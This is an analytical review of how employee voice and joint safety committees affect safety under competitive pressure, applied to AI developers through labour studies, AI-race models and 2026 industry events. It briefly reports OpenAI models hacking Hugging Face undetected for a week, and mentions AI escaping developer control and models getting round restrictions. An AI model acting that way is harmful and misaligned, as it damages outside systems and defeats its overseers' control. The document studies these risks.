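# Employee Voice and Safety Under Competitive Pressure: Evidence from Other Industries and Its Use at AI Developers

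## What employee voice is, and what it would have to do at an AI developer

Employee voice is any means by which staff try to change an employer's decisions while they still work there. Examples include a nurse objecting to a staffing rota and a union bargaining over how a mine props up its roof. Workers in dangerous trades have used voice over safety for well over a century, and the law in many countries now backs some forms of it. Voice over safety has also become an issue at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff fear that competition pushes these companies into racing, which means spending less time or money on safety to keep up with a rival or stay ahead of one. Whether the older mechanisms could help such staff depends on what those mechanisms do and how closely AI developers resemble the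 workplaces where they have been used.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Parents at a bad school, for example, can move to another district or campaign in the school board election. Exit works like a market, by taking customers away from organisations that perform badly, while voice works more like politics.

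Hirschman said little about jobs. Two American labour economists, Freeman and Medoff (1979), applied his distinction between exit and voice to them in *The Two Faces of Unionism*. Exit at work means quitting or threatening to quit. Voice means telling the employer what ought to change, and they argued that in a large firm workers do this through a union. They gave two reasons why workers need to act as a group. First, safety is a shared good, like lighting or heating. If one worker spends months getting a machine guard fitted, everybody on the line benefits, so each worker has a reason to leave the effort to somebody else. Second, an employer can fire a worker who protests, so protesting alone is dangerous for anyone who cannot afford to lose the job.

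Freeman and Medoff's most direct evidence on voice and exit concerns quitting. In one large household survey, union members quit about 45 per cent less often than comparable workers on the same pay, and industry figures for manufacturing showed a reduction of between 34 and 48 per cent. This fits the idea that people who can complain have less need to leave. It is not conclusive, because unions also win pensions and seniority rights, which would keep people in their jobs whether or not anyone listened to them. The labour-relations scholar David Lewin made the more basic objection that Freeman and Medoff emphasised voice but said little about power, which a theory of conflict at work must include. A committee that managers can ignore lets its members speak but gives them no power over decisions.

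One part of the theory is almost reversed at an AI developer. Freeman and Medoff argued that a firm without a union attends to its marginal workers, those whom a small change in conditions would attract or drive away, who tend to be young and mobile. It can largely disregard older staff whose skills and accumulated rights tie them to the firm. A union depends on the votes of all its members, so it represents the average member, and people who cannot easily leave gain influence.

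At an AI developer, the mobile worker is often the star researcher. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported pay packages reaching hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and quoted an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep such people. These researchers get a hearing without a union because their threat to leave is credible. An engineer who maintains the testing software, and whom the company could replace in a month, is in a position much closer to the miner's. Even star researchers' influence has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate. OpenAI said the three had broken the trust that the security of its systems depends on.

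### The mechanisms

Workers can turn a complaint into pressure in several ways. A joint safety committee is a standing body of worker and management representatives that inspects hazards and recommends changes. Most Canadian jurisdictions require one in workplaces above a certain size, normally with as many workers as managers and with power only to advise (Bernard, 1995, *Canada*). The right to refuse protects a worker who declines a task they believe is dangerous. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates terms of employment for a whole group of staff. A union campaign at Google DeepMind aims to make this possible there.

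Reporting means taking a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, inside the company or at a regulator. Petitions and resignations work through publicity and the loss of people the company needs. The two can happen together. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. Finally, staff can press for agreements under which rival companies accept the same limit at the same time.

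### What voice can do for safety

Voice can do four separate jobs, and a mechanism that is good at one may be useless for another.

Employee voice can pass on information. The people who do the work often learn of a hazard before anyone else, and outsiders who rely on the employer's paperwork may never learn of it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a US Government Accountability Office report on official checks of injury records, found that inspectors did not routinely interview workers, although workers were the only source of data that did not come from the employer. It recommended that inspectors start interviewing them. Information also has to arrive in time to matter. *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives* (Walters, Nichols and colleagues, 2005) explains that consultation in British law means more than issuing instructions. It requires communication in both directions,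 early enough to be useful, and with some implication that action will follow.

Voice can also make an unsafe choice costly for the employer. Under an agreement that the United Mine Workers of America negotiated, a mine's safety committee can shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) lists this power alongside the committees' more ordinary work, such as carrying out their own inspections and accompanying government inspectors. A closed section produces no coal, so a manager who lets the roof deteriorate risks losing production. A researcher whose departure would delay a model by months can cause a comparable loss by leaving, without any formal power.

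Employee voice can also hold managers to their promises. Most large employers have safety rules, and the pressure to break them tends to rise when they become expensive to follow. Freeman and Medoff found that 99 per cent of major US union contracts let workers file a grievance when management broke the terms, and that 95 per cent sent unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. Few non-union firms had anything similar. AI developers publish safety policies that set out which tests they will run before releasing a model. These policies are also promises, but the company can usually rewrite them, and an employee who thinks it has broken one has no arbitrator to go to.

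The last job of employee voice is to coordinate across firms. The miners' power to close a section came from a contract with an employers' body, the Bituminous Coal Operators' Association, so it applied to competing operators at once. This matters under competitive pressure because a manager who cuts a test short to beat a rival may already know what the test was for, and better information will not change that decision. Consequences for cutting the test short may change it, but the firm with the most determined staff then bears a burden that its rivals escape. Employees of AI developers have made some attempts to act across company lines. Curi counts more than 1,000 people who backed the "pacing the frontier" petition, but a petition does not bind any of the companies.

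### The basic statutes

Two US laws set most of the rules on employee voice. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form a union, to bargain through it, and to act together over their working conditions even where no union exists. Lawyers call this last right protected concerted activity. Freeman and Medoff point out that, under the courts' reading, the act protects workers from retaliation when they protest as a group but not when one protests alone. The act also excludes supervisors, who could include senior researchers who direct the work of others.

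The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure their employees. It created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards and inspects workplaces. In 2009, GAO reported that OSHA was responsible for about 112.5 million private-sector workers. Neither US law gives workers a general right to sit on a safety committee. Bernard writes that under the North American system, workers have little or no right to take part in decisions outside collective bargaining, and treats Canada's compulsory committees as a major departure from that system.

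The British counterparts are the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Regulations made under the 1974 act in 1977 let recognised unions appoint safety representatives, whom the employer must consult. The 1974 act also goes further than the American one by making employers owe a duty to people who do not work for them but whom their activities put at risk.

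### How safety is measured

Researchers need to count accidents to find out whether any of this makes work safer, and only some accidents are easy to count. Deaths are hard to hide, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a dedicated census of fatal injuries at work. For non-fatal injuries, BLS relies on a survey that draws on employers' own records. A minor injury appears in those records only if the worker mentions it and the employer writes it down.

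Workers and employers both have reasons not to report injuries. In GAO's survey of doctors and other practitioners who treat injured workers, 67 per cent had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. More than a third had been pressured to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would stay out of the employer's records. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one agreed to certify that first aid was enough. Employers worry that reported injuries will raise their insurance premiums and lose them contracts to firms with lower injury rates. BLS's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* (2014) also lists employees' fear among the reasons injuries go uncounted, along with others such as complicated definitions.

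Britain's national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that 126 workers died in accidents in 2025/26. Its latest figures for non-fatal injuries are 680,000 from a household survey of workers and 59,219 from employers' reports. Concealment does not account for all of that gap, because the survey includes injuries that required no time off and employers have to report only the more serious ones.

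Workers seem to report fewer accidents when they fear losing their jobs. Recorded accident rates fall in recessions, and *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) considers two explanations. Work might become safer when factories slow down, or workers who can carry on despite an injury might not report it, because they expect the next dismissals to fall on people who have reported accidents and a new job would be hard to find. Deaths should fall along with injuries if work becomes safer, but not if workers are only keeping quiet. In data from 16 OECD countries, higher unemployment went with fewer recorded non-fatal accidents but had no such relation to deaths. The workers' fear seems to have some basis, since *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, by Boone, van Ours and colleagues, found in Austrian employment records that people who had reported an accident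 were more likely to lose their jobs later.

Statisticians call the resulting error reporting bias, and it can make a safety improvement look like a failure. The recorded injury rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of injuries that are recorded. Suppose a plant has 10 injuries a year per 100 workers and records half of them, for a recorded rate of 5. After the workers unionise, the true rate falls to 8, but they no longer fear dismissal and now report 80 per cent of injuries. The recorded rate rises by 28 per cent, to 6.4, even though the true rate has fallen by 20 per cent.

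Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, which are hard to conceal, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but they recorded more injuries in total. It would be odd for the same mines to be safer against death and traumatic injury but more dangerous in every other way, so union mines probably reported more of the injuries that occurred. Any study that judges worker voice by total recorded injuries is therefore biased against it.

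### Harm to people outside the company

The comparison between mines and AI developers has a serious weakness. A miners' safety committee protects miners, who breathe the dust and work under the roof, so they have every reason to inspect the mine and complain about hazards. The gravest harms that people expect from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a system escaping its developers' control, would fall mostly on third parties, people who neither work for the company nor deal with it. The staff would share the danger, but they are a few thousand people among billions, and their salaries and shares depend on the company's success. Freeman and Medoff's free-rider problem gets much worse when the whole world shares the benefit of safety, rather than the workers on one factory floor. A union that faithfully represented its average member might well ask for better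 share options before it asked for a slower release.

However, some AI employees, including Coxon, have plainly acted on behalf of people outside the company. Other industries also harm outsiders. Batey's *Work-related Fatalities* summarises British figures for 2025/26, which show that 104 members of the public died in work-related accidents, almost as many as the number of workers who did. But those deaths recur every year in similar numbers, and a regulator can count them and see whether a new rule has helped.

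An AI catastrophe might happen only once, which would be too few events to estimate whether employee voice makes one less likely. Even in mining, where deaths were regular, Morantz had 18 years of data and could say only that unions were associated with somewhere between 29 and 83 per cent fewer deaths. Until a catastrophe happens, careful and reckless developers will have the same record of none. Smaller incidents, such as a model getting round a restriction or someone skipping a safety test, are more common, but they are counted only if staff notice them and are willing to report them. The count is therefore open to the same bias as a factory's record of strained backs. A developer with a long list of incidents may be careless, or its staff may be less afraid to report them.

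## How competition affects safety

Factories, mines and airlines have accidents often enough for economists to test whether pressure on a firm makes it more dangerous. It usually does, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of pressure. In some cases, safety improved when theory predicted it would get worse.

### Why firms cut safety first

A manager who has to save money this quarter looks for cuts that will do no visible harm until later, and cuts to safety spending often fit that description. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, drew on conversations with safety practitioners to explain why. The returns, such as fewer stoppages and lawsuits, arrive over years, and serious accidents are so rare that a manager can hardly show investors what a given outlay achieved. The costs are much easier to see. For example, many plants lock off a faulty machine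 until someone repairs it, and lose its output in the meantime. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees, on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

The risk of closure further weakens a firm's incentive to prevent accidents. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) points out that a firm pays for an accident only if it is still trading when the costs come due. Suppose that skipping a repair saves $600,000 today but leads to injuries that will cost the firm $1 million next year in insurance premiums and lost output. A firm with a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year expects to pay $900,000, so it makes the repair. A firm with a 50 per cent chance expects to pay $500,000, so it skips the repair, even though the danger to workers is the same.

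Injured workers and their families, not the firm, bear some of the cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar gap in a model of AI development. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all of them, yet each goes faster than they would jointly choose, partly because it ignores its rivals' ruin. The developers also ignore the public's losses.

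### What happened to injuries under pressure

The most direct test of how competition affects safety comes from American manufacturing. McManus and Schaur used injury reports that OSHA collected from 172,188 plants between 1996 and 2007, when Chinese imports were growing rapidly. Imports can also rise because American demand is booming, which may itself change injury rates, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth that originated in China. Imports in a typical industry grew by about 128 per cent over five years. Growth on that scale added about 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and 10 points at the median plant, but had no clear effect at the largest. In the version published in 2016, they valued the extra risk at the smallest plants as equivalent to a pay cut of 1 to 2 per cent.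 The true increase in injuries may have been larger, since workers who fear for their jobs tend to hide them.

Managers of large listed companies worry about disappointing the stock market, even though they rarely expect their companies to close. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that only just meet a forecast have often strained to do so. In the sample of 868 firms, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After controls for other differences, the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher at the firms that met or just beat forecasts. Injuries were higher where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where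 each worker was producing more.

This is a correlation, and firms that narrowly beat a forecast may differ from others in ways the controls missed. However, the link was weaker where injuries cost the employer more. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of the study, Caskey and Ozel report a weaker link in states with expensive injury compensation and at firms that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. The link was also weaker in heavily unionised industries.

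Cohn and Wardlaw studied how firms' debt and cash flow affect workplace injuries, using injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. The debt itself might not have caused the injuries, since heavy machinery makes good collateral for a loan and also injures people. So they also studied three outside events that changed firms' cash flow: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The three events affected largely different firms, so it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would explain all the results. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety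 also worsened when lenders put pressure on firms that had broken the terms of their loans.

When a firm loses customers to a rival, it also loses cash that pays for maintenance. Debt and profit forecasts are therefore relevant to competition, though they are distinct from it.

Airlines are a useful case because their accidents kill customers as well as staff and are very hard to conceal. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the next year, which at the rates of the early 1980s meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. That estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that good managers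 produce both higher profits and better safety. The effect was strongest at the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest.

Rose also notes in a footnote that accident risk in her data did not rise after the US government deregulated the airline industry in 1978. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and passengers and insurers had strong reasons to punish a dangerous airline. More competition need not cause more accidents when somebody outside the firm can see the danger and penalize the firm for it.

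Metal mines became less safe when prices rose, although most of these studies suggest that richer firms are safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used movements in world metal prices, which no single American mine controls, to study how mines responded when their output suddenly became more valuable. For each 1 per cent rise in the price, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent and safety violations by 0.13 per cent. Mines also worked longer hours. But injuries at a mine fell when the price rose for a metal produced by a different mine with the same owner, which could bring in cash without giving the first mine a reason to dig faster. Charles and colleagues conclude that cash makes mines safer, but that a high price has a larger opposite effect because mines lose more revenue for every hour they spend on training or repairs.

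The leading AI developers resemble a copper mine in a boom more than a small factory losing orders to China. They can raise money for safety research, but each week of extra testing delays a product that customers are waiting for. If the mining result also applies to AI developers, a larger safety budget would help but would not remove the main pressure, which is to release products quickly.

Several results do not fit this pattern. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, so Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on debt suggest that injuries should rise after a buyout. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent after buyouts of listed companies, compared with similar workplaces. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the new owners had probably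 not just discouraged injury reporting. The improvement was smaller where the buyout left the company with more debt, consistent with the earlier findings. It was larger at companies that many stock analysts had followed, perhaps because managers no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, though Cohn and colleagues treat that explanation as speculative.

Yet *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms with more analysts. Both findings could be true if analysts' questions improve safety while their forecasts damage it, but nobody has shown this. Demand does not have a consistent effect either. In *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, Li and Liang (2022) estimate that an extra $1,000 of exports per worker cut injuries in US manufacturing by 0.7 per cent, whereas the price boom in the mines raised them.

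The evidence suggests that firms let safety slip when they are close to an outcome they badly want to avoid, such as closure or a missed forecast, or when delay becomes unusually expensive. It does not show that competition harms safety in general.

### A model of an AI race

Delay hurts a competitor most when only the winner gets anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this situation, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

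Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small.

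In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

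*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but with five teams it is still 60 per cent.

Surprisingly, the risk with two teams in the same example (*μ* = 1 and *e* = 1) rises from 50 to 67 per cent if every team knows every other team's capability. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close behind can't take many precautions without risking the lead. More competitors usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors.

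Teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the risk is low, while the leader stops and waits if it is high. At levels in between, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

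When firms can respond to each other, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignorance made teams safer. The version in which firms can respond seems more realistic, since AI developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely. But it assumes that both firms agree on where the danger begins, and real developers don't.

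*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent would make people more careful, but it made no detectable difference. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The results suggest that a warning about danger may have less effect than seeing a rival pull ahead. However, they are weak evidence about companies, because the last two patterns come from an unplanned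 analysis and participants put only themselves at risk.

### Resistance at one firm and at two

A smaller example shows what staff could change. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A fast developer loses 20 on average from accidents. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

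| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

If firm B is careful, firm A earns 60 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 30 by being fast and 20 by being careful. A earns more by being fast in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both firms are therefore fast and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

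If A's staff resist by refusing rushed work or threatening to leave, they lower A's payoff from being fast by *k*. A then gets 60 − *k* or 30 − *k* from being fast, compared with 50 or 20 from being careful. When *k* is above 10, A does better by being careful whatever B does.

B's staff have not resisted, so B stays fast. Its payoff rises from 30 to 60, and A's falls from 30 to 20. The chance that a fast firm wins drops only from 100 to 80 per cent, so A's employees have hurt their own company for a modest gain in safety. Their managers can truthfully tell them that the rival will probably win. If *k* is above 10 at both firms, both turn careful and each earns 50, which is more than either earned in the race. Managers therefore have good reason to fight resistance that affects only their own company and to welcome resistance that also binds their rival, for example through a shared agreement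 or a law.

Gan reaches a similar result in a much more detailed model of three AI developers. When one developer slows to the pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, compared with 69 months under that rule. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

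The weak point of the two-firm example is its assumption that a fast firm expects to lose only 20 from its own accidents. If it expected to lose more than 30, being careful would be more profitable even without resistance from staff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is more dangerous and less beneficial than its supporters assume, so a self-interested developer or country should not race. That may be right, but a developer that expects outsiders to bear most of the harm could still expect to gain from racing, because its decision depends on the losses it expects to bear itself.

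### Competitive pressure at AI developers

Pacing the Frontier (2026), the July statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the claim comes from senior leaders as well as junior staff. Executives have an interest in believing it, however, because it explains why their own companies have not slowed down.

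The companies' written safety policies also allow for competitive pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it promised to announce any adjustment publicly. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

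Each clause is defensible on its own, because a company that holds back while a reckless rival goes ahead may achieve little. Together, the clauses mean that one developer's lapse can loosen the rules at others. They also make it harder for an employee to hold the company to its rules, since the policy itself allows the company to loosen them.

In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI slowed the release of a model over safety concerns without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic, to slow down. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could break into well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter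 security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before a further OpenAI announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

After a short delay, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the first announcement. Some of the caution also followed an accident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then stopped training new models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the changes around Astra included an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it before staff start using it internally.

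In the two-firm example, a firm slows down without pressure from its staff once its own expected losses from a bad release are large enough to make caution the better choice. OpenAI may have been in that position, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public soon after an embarrassing security failure, and a release that led to another break-in would have hurt the company itself. A harder test would be a model that mainly endangered people outside the company, and that OpenAI could withhold only by letting a competitor take the lead for a year.

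## Joint safety committees

A joint safety committee gives workers a regular meeting with managers about hazards, so they need not threaten to strike or resign each time they want something fixed. Such committees are common. *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees* (Morse, Bracker and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1993 survey that found them in 75 per cent of American companies with more than 50 employees and 31 per cent of smaller ones. Showing that they make work safer is harder, and their effect seems to depend on what managers do with the committee's advice.

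### Who sits on a committee and what it can do

In 1972 Saskatchewan passed Canada's first general law requiring joint safety committees, and most other provinces followed. Bernard describes how these laws worked in the early 1990s. Managers chose their own members. Where there was a union, it decided how to choose the workers' members, and elsewhere the workers chose them. Most laws did not specify how non-union workers should do this, which left room for an employer to steer the choice. The two sides shared leadership of the committee.

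Worker members could inspect the workplace, investigate accidents and accompany government inspectors, all on paid time. Most laws barred employers from punishing them for doing so. Workers also had a right to know about hazards, which in practice meant labels and safety data sheets for dangerous materials.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Oregon's *Rules for ORS 654.176* (Oregon Revised Statutes, 2015) require equal numbers of employer and employee members, and the employee members either volunteer or are elected by their colleagues. Connecticut requires at least half the members to be hourly workers rather than managers, but Morse and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the committee chairs they surveyed there were managers or supervisors.

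### When management declines

Most committees can only make recommendations. In Ontario, management must answer a recommendation in writing within 21 days. Oregon OSHA's *Safety Committees and Safety Meetings* requires a response "within a reasonable time". Management may still refuse, but a written answer leaves a record that a union or an inspector can use later.

Bernard found that most Canadian laws did not provide for a deadlocked committee. In Quebec, the exception, either side could take a dispute to a provincial commission, whose decision was binding. Quebec's committees could also choose workers' protective equipment, which the employer then had to buy.

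A committee that can stop work, as some American mine committees can, has a much stronger position than one that cannot. In 1990, an Ontario bill would have let a committee's trained worker member stop seriously dangerous work without management's agreement. Businesses objected, and the final law required the trained worker and management members to agree. If they disagreed, work continued until an inspector came, although individual workers could still refuse to do it. A worker member could act alone only if the employer granted that power or an adjudicator found that requiring joint agreement did not protect workers.

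### Whether committees reduce injuries

Comparing injury rates at workplaces with and without safety committees can understate the committees' benefit, because firms often set one up in response to high injury rates. Suppose committees reduce injuries at dangerous plants from 8 to 6 per 100 workers, while safer plants, with a rate of 4, never set one up. Plants with committees will then have an injury rate 50 per cent higher than the others, even though the committees cut it by a quarter.

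This problem, called selection, can also make committees look better than they are. Managers who care about safety may both set up a committee and maintain their machines. A firm that sets up a committee after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year anyway.

The best-known result in favour of joint safety committees comes from Britain. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) analysed 432 private manufacturing plants from a 1990 national survey, controlling for factors such as size, industry and the share of manual workers. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions appointed all the employee members of a safety committee. British regulators cited the study as evidence that union safety representatives and joint committees were associated with "over 50% fewer injuries".

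Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey and got very different results. The table gives each team's estimate of injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Who handled safety | Reilly, Paci and Holl | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions chose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
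| Safety committee, unions chose some employee members | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions chose no employee members | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the reanalysis, none of these three kinds of committee differed from management alone by more than chance could explain. The original model had about 40 variables for only 432 plants, and some industry categories contained fewer than five plants. Small differences in how the two teams classified plants could therefore change the results a great deal. Even the original estimates were poor evidence for union committees in particular, because committees with no union appointees did almost as well as committees with only union appointees.

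Nichols and colleagues then estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 at plants with any joint arrangement and 3.4 at plants with none, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, which counted more kinds of injury, the gap was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3.

Nichols and colleagues also tried to correct for selection by using pay to help predict which plants had joint arrangements. They estimated a large effect, with 26 injuries per 1,000 at plants with joint arrangements and 36 at the others. But the method assumes that pay has no other connection with injuries, which is doubtful, and both estimates are far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded for manufacturing. They concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone, and the results supporting even that conclusion are fragile.

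American studies have also found no benefit from merely having a committee. *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* (Boden, Hall and colleagues, 1984) compared survey replies from 127 Massachusetts manufacturers with government inspection records. Among the 74 unionised firms, those with joint committees had no fewer complaints to OSHA, and no fewer serious violations found per hour of inspection, than those without. Boden and colleagues used these indirect measures of danger because too few firms would share their accident records.

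Pennsylvania provides a larger test. Since 1994 it has given firms with a certified joint committee a 5 per cent discount on workers' compensation insurance, which pays for workplace injuries. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *PA Workplace Safety Committee Certification Program* sets the conditions for certification, including monthly meetings, at least two representatives each for the employer and employees, and training for every member.

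Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that firms with more injuries were more likely to join the programme. They therefore matched participants with other firms that had a similar estimated chance of joining, and compared changes in injury rates. Rates fell no faster at the participants. But among participants the state had audited, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied badly. Firms that trained their committee members had fewer injuries, but too many firms ignored the training requirement and others for the programme to have a detectable effect overall.

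In a 2008 version of the study, Liu and colleagues judged that carrying out the programme properly probably prevents injuries. That is plausible, but selection could also explain the result, because a firm that trains its committee members is probably careful about other safety matters too.

More recent insurance data are no more encouraging. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers 2006 to 2022. On average, participants' losses would have justified a 2 per cent surcharge instead of the 5 per cent discount they received. The premiums already account for the risks of each industry and often for a firm's past claims, so dangerous firms joining the program would not fully explain the result. But the figures do not show that committees caused the extra losses. Workers with an active committee may claim for more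 of their injuries.

Clearer evidence for committees comes from a 2001 comparison of US states by Smitha and colleagues, cited by Morse and colleagues, in which compulsory committees had the largest effect on injury rates of all the state-level factors studied. Compulsion reduces the selection problem because safe and dangerous firms alike must have a committee. However, states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect injuries.

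### Working committees and nominal ones

Many committees barely function. Bernard describes a 1986 study of more than 3,000 Ontario workplaces. Of the workplaces required to have a committee, 93 per cent had one, but only about 22 per cent of the workplaces with committees fully complied with the law. According to the study, a committee without training, information and a real role in running the business leads to "self-deception".

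Boden and colleagues interviewed committee members at 13 Massachusetts firms to find out what made safety committees effective. Members rated their committee as more effective where management was committed to safety. Meeting frequency, committee size and having a formal agenda made no clear difference to the ratings. Firms with highly rated committees had far fewer inspections prompted by complaints. Inspectors also seemed to find fewer serious violations at these firms, but the sample was so small that this result could be due to chance.

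Committees whose members had more powers tended to be at firms with more serious violations. This could be chance, or dangerous firms may give their committees more to do, so the finding does not show that the powers are useless.

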